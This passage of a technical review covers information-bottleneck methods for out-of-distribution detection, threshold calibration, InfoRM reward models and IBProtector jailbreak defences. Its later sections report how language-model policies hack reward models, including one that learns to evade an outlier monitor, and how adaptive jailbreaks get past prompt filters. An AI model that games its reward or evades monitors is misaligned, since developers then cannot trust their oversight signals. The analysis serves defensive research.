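Gondkar and colleagues trained their network on every MNIST digit except 8, which served as a near OOD input. Their other unfamiliar images were clothing from Fashion-MNIST and two kinds of random noise. The network followed the original VIB design for digits. They compared a network trained with β = 0.001 to one trained with β = 0, which removes the penalty. Both classified about 98.4% of the known digits correctly.

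| Images | Mean rate, β = 0 | Mean rate, β = 0.001 | Mean entropy of the prediction, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known digits, training images | 3,021 | 16.03 | 0.01 |
| Known digits, test images | 3,061 | 15.95 | 0.03 |
| Unseen digit 8 | 2,139 | 13.39 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian noise | 3,379 | 4,939 | 0.13 |
| Uniform noise | 4,892 | 8,987 | 0.10 |

With compression, noise is very easy to detect because its mean rate is hundreds of times that of a known digit. Without compression, the mean rate of uniform noise is only 1.6 times that of a known digit. The penalty reduced the digits' rates by a factor of about 190 but did not apply to noise, which was not in the training data.

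### Why the unseen digit passes as normal

The 8s have a lower mean rate than the digits the network was trained on, so a detector that flags only high rates will miss nearly all of them.

Gondkar and colleagues attribute this to the shapes that digits share. An 8 consists of two loops, and loops also occur in 0, 6 and 9, so the encoder can represent an 8 with features it already uses. The decoder was never trained on two stacked loops, so its prediction is uncertain.

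The reference distribution probably contributes too. It is a standard Gaussian, which is densest at zero, but the classes have to lie away from zero for the decoder to tell them apart. In the earlier example, where the two classes have code means of 5 and −5, an image at the centre of either class has a rate of 12.5 nats. An unfamiliar image that resembles both classes equally may have a code mean of 0 and so a rate of zero. If the reference is instead an equal mixture of the two classes, the unfamiliar image has the higher rate, about 9 nats. *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* used such a mixture, which may be one reason the rate worked well there. The network with β = 0 also gave the 8s lower rates, so compression is not the main cause.

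The 8s show that low scores do not always indicate normal inputs. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) gives the usual argument for a one-sided test, which flags only high scores: if low scores always indicate normal inputs, allocating all the permitted false alarms to high scores catches the most unusual ones. A two-sided test would flag the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% instead.

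The published figures allow a rough estimate of the difference, but they need some interpretation first. The rate's AUROC on 8s is 0.688, which would normally mean that 8s tend to have higher rates than known digits, yet their mean rate is lower. A few known digits with extremely high rates may be pulling up the known digits' mean. More likely, the AUROC was calculated with low rates treated as suspicious, in which case flagging high rates would give an AUROC of 0.312, worse than chance.

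If this second reading is right and both groups have Gaussian rates with the same spread, the two means and the AUROC imply a standard deviation of about 3.7 nats. This gives the following results at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Test | Flags rates | Estimated share of 8s flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, high | above 22.0 | 1% |
| Two-sided | below 8.7 or above 23.2 | 11% |
| One-sided, low | below 9.9 | 17% |

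The two-sided test would still catch all the noise, because the noise has rates in the thousands, far above the upper threshold even after it rises from 22.0 to 23.2. It would catch about ten times as many 8s as the high-only test but still miss nine in ten. The low-only test catches more 8s but misses all the noise, and nobody would choose it without already knowing what the unfamiliar images look like.

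### Flagging an image if either score is high

Entropy is a much better signal for the 8s, so Gondkar and colleagues set a 95th-percentile threshold for each score and flag an image if its rate or entropy exceeds the threshold for that score. The table gives AUROCs. "Confidence" is the highest class probability, and low values count as suspicious.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence, β = 0 | Confidence, β = 0.001 | Entropy, β = 0.001 | Rate, β = 0.001 | Rate or entropy, β = 0.001 |
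|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen digit 8 | 0.894 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.688 | 0.863 |
| Clothing | 0.742 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.808 | 0.947 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.561 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uniform noise | 0.884 | 0.507 | 0.513 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.874 | 0.953 |

At a stated false positive rate of 5%, the combined rule caught 92.0% of the unfamiliar images on average. The baseline, which used the confidence of the network with β = 0, caught 60.1%. Noise images make up half of this average, and the combined rule caught all of them. It also caught far more of the clothing images than the baseline did (90.5% against 42.7%), but its lead was smaller on the unseen digit (77.6% against 70.5%).

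On the 8s, the combination has a lower AUROC than entropy alone, because the rate adds false alarms on known digits and hardly any correct detections of 8s. The combination is still reasonable for someone who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

The choice of the 8 also favoured entropy. Gondkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each digit left out in turn, using shorter training. Entropy's AUROC averaged 0.907 and was highest for the 8, at 0.960. The rate's AUROC ranged from 0.509 for the 0 to 0.844 for the 9.

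Compression reduced the AUROC of the network's confidence for detecting uniform noise from 0.884 to 0.507, which is close to chance. This is probably because noise lands far from the centre of the code space. If nearly all of the noise's 8,987 nats come from the means, its code lies about 134 units from zero, while a known digit with a rate of 16 nats is at most 5.7 units away. The decoder is linear, so the differences between its class scores tend to grow in proportion to that distance, and one class can easily receive nearly all the probability.

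Gondkar and colleagues report that compression made the network's confidence more trustworthy, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 1.35 to 0.83 percentage points. But they measured this only on known digits, and the improvement doesn't extend to noise.

### Two thresholds can double the false alarms

If two thresholds each flag 5% of normal images, the combined rule flags from 5% of them, if both thresholds flag the same images, to 10%, if they flag no image in common. If the two are independent, it flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

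The combined rule's "5% false positive rate" may therefore be close to 10%, but Gondkar and colleagues don't report a measured value. In a fair comparison, the baseline would have the same false positive rate, which would raise its result above 60.1%.

One simple remedy is to set each threshold at the 97.5th percentile, which keeps the total share of normal images flagged at or below 5% but is stricter than necessary when the scores overlap. Another is to convert each score to its percentile among normal images and set one threshold on the higher of the two percentiles. This accounts for the overlap and will usually catch more abnormal inputs.

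### Why the threshold needs images the network hasn't seen

The training set is the easiest normal data to use, but a network usually scores its training images as more normal than new ones. In the digit experiment, the mean entropy was 0.01 on training images and 0.03 on test images of the same digits. A threshold based on training entropies would be too low, and the detector would flag too many normal images.

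The error can be large. If the entropies in both sets followed exponential distributions with these means, the 95th percentile of the training entropies would be 0.03, and 37% of new normal images would exceed it. Real entropies are probably more skewed, so the 37% is only an illustration. The rate may be less affected, because its mean hardly differed between the two sets (16.03 and 15.95), although similar means don't guarantee similar 95th percentiles.

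The standard solution is to split the normal data into one part that trains the model and another, the calibration set, that determines the threshold (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Each part is then smaller. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (2025) describes this trade-off in searches for unusual patterns in physics data. Selecting the most unusual region and testing it on the same data gives the wrong error rates, while using separate data leaves less for both steps. In *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025), a threshold from held-out data produced the intended false positive rate of 5%.

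The same precaution applies to any statistics the score uses. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text in training data, estimates the mean and covariance of normal text from one set of documents and the threshold from another.

### The held-out rule and its guarantee

Even on held-out data, a percentile only fixes the share of calibration scores above the threshold. *DANTE* (2026), which sets a threshold at the 99th percentile of 150,000 normal segments of gravitational-wave data, warns that this does not by itself establish a false positive rate on new data. A small correction gives a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states the rule for n held-out scores and a target false positive rate α:

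threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,000 scores and a target of 5%, 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score.

This can be proved by ranking the score of one new normal image together with the 1,000 calibration scores. If all 1,001 images come independently from the same source and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The detector flags the image only if its score ranks in the top 50, which happens with probability 50/1,001, or 4.995%. With the 950th score as the threshold, the probability would be 51/1,001, just over 5%.

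This argument doesn't depend on the network or the shape of the score distribution. The guarantee holds even for a useless score, because the rule limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any unusual images. In particular, an attacker can look for an input that scores below the threshold.

The rule needs at least 19 calibration scores for a 5% target. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score. Some systems always use the highest score, so their false positive rate depends on the amount of calibration data. According to *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a study of software that detects computer intrusions, the expected rate is then 1/(N + 1) for N calibration scores. Using a smaller sample of one detector's calibration data raised its median number of false positives from 2 to 464, without any change to the detector.

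The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. The false positive rate of a particular detector will usually lie between 3.7% and 6.4% with 1,000 scores, and between 1.6% and 9.9% with 100. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an average guarantee may not satisfy someone with only one calibration set, since an unlucky set gives too many false alarms for as long as the detector uses it.

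A stricter rule limits the chance of an unlucky set. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, chooses the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false positive rate is no higher than the target. For 1,000 scores and a 5% target, this means using the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st. The number of normal images required rises quickly as the target falls:

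| Target false positive rate | Minimum number of calibration images |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the same kind of high-confidence limit for detectors that combine several scores.

Deng tested the stricter rule on photographs of industrial parts, with 150 calibration images and a target false positive rate of 10%. On the first data set, the average false positive rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On the second, one of six runs reached 12.3%, which can happen because the confidence is only 95%. The share of defects caught varied much more. One detector had an AUROC of 0.974, but it caught between 45.5% and 87.9% of defects across three random divisions of the normal images.

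### When normal data isn't quite normal

The proof assumes that calibration images and new normal images come from the same source. If people start writing with thicker pens, every score may shift, and the 5% would then no longer apply. The threshold would have to be set again using new calibration images.

The calibration set may also contain a few unusual images that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes a detector flag too few images. Suppose ten outliers with very high scores are mixed in with 1,000 normal images. The rule then selects the 961st score out of 1,010 as the threshold, and the false positive rate falls to 4.0%. With this higher threshold, the detector also misses more unusual images.

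Deleting the highest scores can remove normal images too. Deleting the ten highest scores from a clean set of 1,000 raises the false positive rate to 5.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check a limited number of the highest-scoring images, such as 50, and remove only the outliers. In their experiments, this caught more outliers without raising the false positive rate above its target.

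The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all normal images, so the false alarms may be concentrated in one group. With nine equally common digits, a detector could flag 45% of the 7s and none of the other digits and still meet the target. A separate threshold for each predicted class would reduce this problem, but each would be set from fewer calibration images.

### How many of the flags are correct

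When suspicious inputs are rare, most flags can be wrong, as in the earlier example of one input in a thousand. If a share π of all inputs is suspicious, the share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

If one input in 1,000 is suspicious, the combined rule's published detection rate of 92% and false positive rate of 5% give a precision of only 1.8%. If the false positive rate is really 10%, precision falls to 0.9%.

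In the intended use, even the better figure means running about 55 simulations for each unfamiliar defect found. Gondkar and colleagues describe the 5% as an acceptable overhead, which may be true if unfamiliar defects are common. Precision would be 16% if one input in 100 were unfamiliar, and 67% if one in ten were.

If one input in 1,000 were out-of-distribution and the detector still caught 92% of these, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. Deng's rule would require about 3,250 calibration images for that target. The detector would probably still catch noise at such a strict threshold, but it would miss many of the 8s, because some known digits are also badly written and have uncertain predictions.

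Recent detectors in other fields have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Precision also depended on the kind of normal cases, since several detectors raised more false alarms on harmless cases that resembled attacks.

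Combining detectors can raise the false positive rate. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, an ensemble had 9.4 times the false positive rate of one of its component detectors. If one image in 100 were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

Another option is to check fewer inputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. This raises precision even if the detector doesn't improve.

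### SPADE and the tail of the scores

It is hard to use percentiles to set a threshold for a very low false positive rate, because few normal scores are that extreme. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high cutoff approximately follow one family of curves. Fitting a curve from this family to the highest scores gives an estimate of how often even higher scores will occur.

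Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, use this idea in a detector called SPADE. It works with any trained classifier, and its score is a distance between internal features instead of a rate. Setting it up takes three steps:

1. For each training image, measure the distance from its features to those of its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
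2. For each class, keep only the distances above a cutoff t.
3. Fit a tail curve to these distances.

SPADE measures the distance from a new image to training images of the predicted class. If the distance is too extreme for that class, the classifier withholds the prediction.

The tail curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(distance > t + z, given distance > t) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A negative ξ means that distances have a maximum, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavy tail, in which very large values are more common.

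Suppose 5% of normal distances exceed a cutoff of 10, by 2 on average. If the tail is exponential, a false positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 17.8. If the tail is heavy, with ξ = 0.5 and the same average excess, it requires 22.1. Using 17.8 there would give a false positive rate of 0.2%, twice the target. The accuracy of the extrapolation therefore depends on the estimate of ξ, whereas the held-out rule works for any tail shape.

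SPADE also fits its curves to training images, which a network often groups more tightly than new ones. Its thresholds may therefore be too low, like thresholds based on training entropies. Each curve describes only distances above the cutoff, so the false positive rate is the fraction of the tail declined multiplied by the fraction of normal distances above the cutoff. If 5% of normal distances exceed the cutoff, declining the top 10% of the fitted tail rejects 0.5% of normal images.

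Atienza and colleagues mainly report AUROCs and false positive rates at thresholds that catch 95% of the suspicious inputs. These thresholds depend on the suspicious inputs, so the results don't test whether the tail curves give the intended false positive rate. SPADE's AUROCs are very close to those of a plain nearest-neighbour distance. For adversarial images based on CIFAR-10, SPADE's average AUROC was 0.861 and the plain distance's was 0.858, and both methods flagged 54% of normal images when set to catch 95% of the attacks. This is unsurprising because converting a distance to a tail probability changes the ranking only where classes have different curves. The tail model had a clearer advantage when the researchers discarded most of the training images, because SPADE's detection stayed stable while detection with the plain distance got worse.

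### What SPADE's guarantee assumes

SPADE comes with a theorem about adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker changes a training image so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. With a stated probability, either SPADE declines to answer or the change has a length of at least

(s − q)/K.

Here s is a distance separating the features of the two classes, q is the largest distance that SPADE accepts for the wrong class, and K is the Lipschitz constant, the most the features can move per unit of change in the image. To be accepted, the altered image must have features within q of the wrong class, so its features must move by at least s − q. This requires a change of at least (s − q)/K in the pixels.

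The theorem requires a valid limit on K and accurate tail curves, and it is useful only if s is larger than q. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, Atienza and colleagues found values of K between about 14 and 16 near the training images. For a representative image, the resulting limit on the length of a change was between 0.0016 and 0.0018. The smallest possible change to an ordinary 8-bit picture, which moves a single colour value by one step out of 255, has a length of 0.0039 when colour values run from 0 to 1, so the guarantee for that image doesn't cover it.

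The theorem's probability also applies to images drawn at random, but an attacker can choose a starting image that is unusually close to another class.

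## Information bottlenecks in reward models and prompt filters for language models

Researchers have also applied information bottlenecks to language models, both as training penalties and as a source of warning signals. The main example is InfoRM, a VIB network that scores a language model's responses while the language model trains to raise those scores. InfoRM's unusual inputs therefore come from the language model, and can become more unusual as training continues. A second method, IBProtector, compresses users' prompts.

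### How a language model exploits a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers. This produces the starting model.
2. They train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared.
3. They train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses with high rewards.

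If the reward model gives two responses the scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%.

A reward model's scores contain errors, and optimisation tends to favour responses that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is about zero, but the response with the highest score has an error of about 3.2. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead a policy that concentrates on the responses the model overrates.

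*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking, also called over-optimisation. The reward model had learned to overrate apologies, so the policy kept apologising for the extra reward, and training collapsed.

### The InfoRM loss

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the conditional objective that CEB also uses, I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y), where X is the text, Z is its code and Y is which response people preferred. It then replaces I(X;Z|Y) with the larger quantity I(X;Z) and bounds that with the rate, so in practice InfoRM is a VIB network. The replacement makes little difference because the two quantities differ by I(Z;Y), which is at most 1 bit when Y is a choice between two responses.

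The encoder is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes. A small network g turns a code into a reward. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l,

loss = −log σ(g(z_w) − g(z_l)) + β × (rate of w + rate of l).

A 128-dimensional code with β = 0.1 gave the best results.

The penalty should remove features irrelevant to people's preferences, but it may not remove the right ones. People often prefer detailed answers, so length helps to predict their choices even if they don't value length itself. Length also takes few bits to encode, so compression could favour it, as it could favour the marker pixel over the shape of a digit. In the experiments, policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, which is encouraging, although the loss doesn't guarantee this.

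Other researchers target such features directly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the code into a part for genuine preferences and a part for features such as verbosity, much like the nuisance-extended bottleneck. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports only a small drop in the correlation between reward and length, from 0.533 to 0.468. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect the policy towards another.

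### Does the bottleneck reduce reward hacking?

Measuring reward hacking requires an independent measure of quality. In a simulation, Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its rankings, with 25% of the rankings deliberately wrong in one version, and then trained a policy against each. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the reward model's own score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the wrong rankings. This is good evidence for the penalty, because the gold model has no bottleneck and was not used to train the policy.

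They also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot using real human preferences, and GPT-4 judged its responses. On requests for help, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.0%. Its lead over WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models, was much smaller. On the general instructions in the AlpacaFarm data set, InfoRM won 30.3% of comparisons with WARM and lost 29.2%.

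In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One baseline combined an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's word probabilities close to those of the starting model. The table shows results on prompts that test whether a model avoids harmful answers. The last column shows results with an added penalty on unusual codes, explained below.

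| Language model | InfoRM: wins / losses against ordinary model with KL penalty | InfoRM with code penalty: wins / losses against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |

InfoRM alone lost more often than it won on two of the four models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on prompts of this kind.

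### Over-optimised responses as outliers

The researchers asked GPT-4 to label responses as hacked if they were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the subject, then plotted the responses in InfoRM's code space. Most hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while the policy's other responses stayed close to them. The same pattern held in the 2025 experiments for all four language models on 15 data sets. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal features were not a reliable sign of hacking.

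The labels cover only crude failures. A fluent, persuasive and false answer might meet none of GPT-4's three criteria, and these plots can't show whether the answer's code would be unusual.

The 2024 paper summarises the outliers with the Cluster Separation Index. An algorithm groups the policy's codes into clusters, and the index adds up

(number of responses in the cluster) × (distance from its centre to the nearest starting-model code).

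If 950 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.2 and 50 form another at a distance of 10, the index is 950 × 0.2 + 50 × 10 = 690. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index rose sharply between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. The proposed stopping rule ends training if the index changes by more than ten times its average previous change. However, the index has no natural threshold, and Miao and colleagues note that it reacts with some delay.

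The 2025 paper uses the squared Mahalanobis distance instead:

D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m),

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the starting model's codes. A shift of 1 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, and as 10 in an independent direction where it is 0.1. In a comparison on one language model, this distance separated the hacked responses clearly, while Euclidean and cosine distances did not.

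### Calibrating the flag

If the starting model's codes are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has dimensions. Miao and colleagues flag a response if its D² is above the 99th percentile of this distribution. For a 128-dimensional code, the average D² is 128 and the threshold is about 168. They track the share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, during training.

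This threshold comes from a formula instead of a percentile of held-out scores, so it depends on the codes being Gaussian. To make the codes more Gaussian, the researchers discard starting-model responses outside a high-probability region. Discarding normal but extreme responses can make the estimated spread too small, and small errors matter when there are many dimensions. If the true variance is 10% larger than the estimate in every direction, the share of normal responses flagged rises from 1% to about 6.6%. The researchers also apply a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more, which could change the distribution again. They show the separation in plots but give no AUROC or measured false positive rate. A percentile of scores from held-out starting-model responses would be a simple check on the threshold.

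Even a correct threshold controls false alarms only on the starting model's responses. Training is supposed to change those responses, so a useful new style of answer could also produce unusual codes.

Developers can examine many responses together, which makes the task easier in one respect than checking a single image. If the true false positive rate is 1%, they should expect about 10 flags among 1,000 independent normal responses, with a standard deviation of about 3. Thirty flags would be strong evidence that the responses had changed, even if nobody could be sure about any one of them. People would still need to read some of the flagged responses to learn whether the change was harmful.

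### Training the policy to avoid the flag

The code penalty in the table subtracts the distance from the reward:

new reward = r(x) − γD(x).

With γ = 0.1, the best setting in the tests, an ordinary response with a reward of 5 and a distance of 11 scores 3.9, while a suspicious response with a reward of 6 and a distance of 25 scores 3.5.

Miao and colleagues justify this by treating the reward as a linear function of the code with uncertain weights. The lowest reward consistent with the data is then the estimated reward minus a multiple of the distance, so the penalty discourages the policy from producing responses unlike those in the data. The proof assumes that the preference data comes from the starting model. In the experiments, the starting models were trained on ShareGPT conversations and the reward models on a separate Anthropic data set, so the proof supports the method only loosely.

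The penalty also makes the distance D weaker evidence about hacking. A policy trained to keep D low will tend to produce few flags, whether it has stopped hacking or has found hacks with ordinary codes. It is much like an attacker who knows the detector. The low outlier rates reported for this method are therefore weak evidence that hacking has stopped. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because the policy wasn't trained against GPT-4.

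Developers can avoid this problem by using InfoRM only as a monitor. In one test, the researchers trained policies with an ordinary reward model and used the share of responses that InfoRM flagged to decide when to stop training. On two data sets, these policies beat ones trained with a KL penalty. InfoRM's encoder doesn't change while the policy trains, so the same response keeps the same code distribution. By contrast, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that the policy's own internal features changed substantially between training steps, even for identical text.

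*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on distance alone. In that study, policies with more conservative initial training produced responses closer to the reward model's training data, yet uncertainty about their rewards increased. The study used cosine distance, which also worked poorly in InfoRM's code space, so it doesn't directly test the Mahalanobis distance.

Detectors can also learn from labelled examples of hacking. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trained a linear classifier on numerical summaries of AI agents' actions. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. InfoRM's flag needs no labelled hacks, so it might catch new kinds, but no comparable error rates exist for it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested a detector on a model that had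 changed since the detector was trained. The detector raised 14 apparent false alarms on whole responses, but a language model judge found reasoning about exploits in ten of them, so measured error rates depend heavily on who or what supplies the labels.

### Compressing prompts before the model answers

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give an answer it would normally refuse. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced IBProtector, which tries to keep only the parts of a prompt needed for the expected answer. For a harmful request, that answer is a refusal. The method doesn't flag prompts, so it needs no threshold.

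A small language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability π of staying in the prompt. Full stops replace the tokens it removes, and the protected model answers the result. Training adjusts only the small model, using

loss = answer loss + α × (mask penalty + λ × continuity penalty).

The answer loss is low if the shortened prompt still leads to the expected answer and to predictions similar to those for the full prompt. The continuity penalty discourages scattered gaps. The mask penalty is, for each token,

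π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)),

with r = 0.5 by default.

This penalty is only loosely related to I(X;Z), because it limits how much the choice of tokens depends on the prompt, not how much of the prompt gets through. At r = 0.5, it is zero when every token has an even chance of being kept, although the remaining half of the prompt still carries plenty of information. It is also symmetric at this value of r, so a token with a 90% chance of being kept adds 0.37 nats, the same as one with a 90% chance of being removed.

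Liu and colleagues tested IBProtector on two open models. The first four rows give the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded. For the first two, IBProtector had been trained on prompts from the same kinds of attack.

| Test | Vicuna 13B, undefended → defended | Llama 2 7B, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the wording of the whole prompt | 87.5% → 19.2% | 67.5% → 16.7% |
| Attack on individual tokens | 82.5% → 1.7% | 27.5% → 0.8% |
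| Three attacks not used in training | 88.6% → 18.9% | 29.0% → 0.7% |
| Adaptive attack | 92% → 52% | 52% → 36% |
| Normal questions answered | 97.8% → 96.5% | 98.7% → 97.0% |

The results on new attacks are impressive, because several other defences failed to transfer. On the first two attacks, however, another defence, Semantic Smooth, did almost as well on Vicuna, at 20.0% and 1.7%. The last row shows only that the models rarely refused 230 trivia questions. The researchers didn't test long documents, which would be harder because any removed word might matter.

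In the adaptive test, the attack revised its prompts in response to the defended model for up to 20 rounds. IBProtector raised the average number of rounds on Vicuna from 6.1 to 15.6, but about half the attempts still succeeded. The test had only 50 cases per model, so the drop from 52% to 36% on Llama 2 could be due to chance. An attacker allowed more rounds would probably succeed more often. IBProtector had been trained on this kind of attack, and the attack didn't use the small model's gradients, so an attacker with full knowledge of the defence might do even better.

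More recent studies of prompt defences in general also find gaps. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, found that long prompts with a lot of reasoning consistently got past several lightweight filters that stopped simpler attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found no defence that was best against every attack, and tests combinations of defences instead. *JailMeter* (2026) applies the bottleneck idea to answers rather than prompts, stripping irrelevant text from a model's response before judging whether a jailbreak succeeded.

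## Detectors of adversarial images, and attackers who know the detector

Like IBProtector, detectors of adversarial images do much worse against an attacker who adapts to them. Researchers have studied this problem for longer in image detectors. Two of these detectors use estimates of mutual information, and their main tests assumed the attacker did not know about the detector.

### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

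*MagNet* (2017) introduces a defence that uses autoencoders trained only on normal images. Its detectors flag any image that differs too much from its reconstruction. If an image passes, a "reformer" replaces it with a reconstruction before classification. The detectors should catch large adversarial changes, and the reformer should remove small ones.

Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, added a detector to MagNet that compares the classifier's prediction for the image with its prediction for the reconstruction. Let C be a class drawn from the predicted probabilities for the image, and C′ a class drawn from those for the reconstruction. The score is

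distance = 1 − I(C;C′) / H(C,C′),

where H(C,C′) is the joint entropy. The distance is 0 if each class determines the other and 1 if they are independent. (The published formula subtracts this quantity from 1, which would reverse the rule, but the description makes the intention clear.)

Calculating I(C;C′) requires the probability of each C′ given each C. Hsu and colleagues estimate these probabilities with a generator that redraws the image as a member of any chosen class. For a handwritten digit, it draws all ten digits in the same style, and the classifier's predictions for them give the probabilities.

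Mutual information is an odd way to measure disagreement between two predictions. If the classifier is certain about both the image and its reconstruction, neither prediction has any uncertainty for the other to reduce, so I(C;C′) is zero whether it classifies both as a 3 or one as a 3 and the other as an 8. For confident predictions, the score therefore depends on the small probabilities assigned to the other classes. On CIFAR-10, MagNet already included a detector that compares the two predictions directly.

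Hsu and colleagues set the threshold to flag five of 1,000 normal validation images (0.5%). With so few images above the threshold, the false positive rate on new images could easily be between 0.2% and 1.0%. The simulated attacker knew the classifier but not that MagNet was protecting it. The table shows the share of attacked images that the defence either flagged or classified correctly, at the attack setting where the new detector helped most. The elastic-net attack is a variant of Carlini–Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

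| Attack | MagNet | MagNet with the new detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, elastic-net | 11.7% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 48.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, elastic-net | 26.4% | 29.4% |

The gain of 32 percentage points on MNIST is large, but more than half of those attacks still succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the detector made almost no difference. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the cause was the generator, which produced much less convincing photographs than digits.

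### A detector trained to maximise mutual information

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks with Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train an encoder to keep as much information about the image as possible, the opposite of a bottleneck. They estimate the information with a scoring network, much as Zhou and colleagues did for adversarial training. They also train a decoder to rebuild nearly the same picture after noise is added to the code, which should give an image and its attacked version similar codes.

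A small classifier then learns to predict labels from these codes. The detector flags an image if the small classifier and the protected classifier predict different classes. Mutual information is therefore only a training objective. The detector doesn't compute a score, so a user can't lower the false positive rate by moving a threshold.

| Data | PGD images flagged | Carlini–Wagner images flagged | Normal images flagged |
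|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.6% | 99.1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 90.1% | 26% |
| Ten classes of ImageNet | 93.0% | 93.4% | 32% |
| All of ImageNet | 98.9% | – | 38% |

(The last false positive rate follows from the published accuracy and detection rate.)

The false positive rates make the detector impractical for photographs, and they may understate the rates in practice because the test used only images that the protected classifier got right. The 98.9% detection rate on ImageNet is also less impressive than it looks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a small classifier that guessed at random would disagree with the protected one on 99.9% of images, whether attacked or normal.

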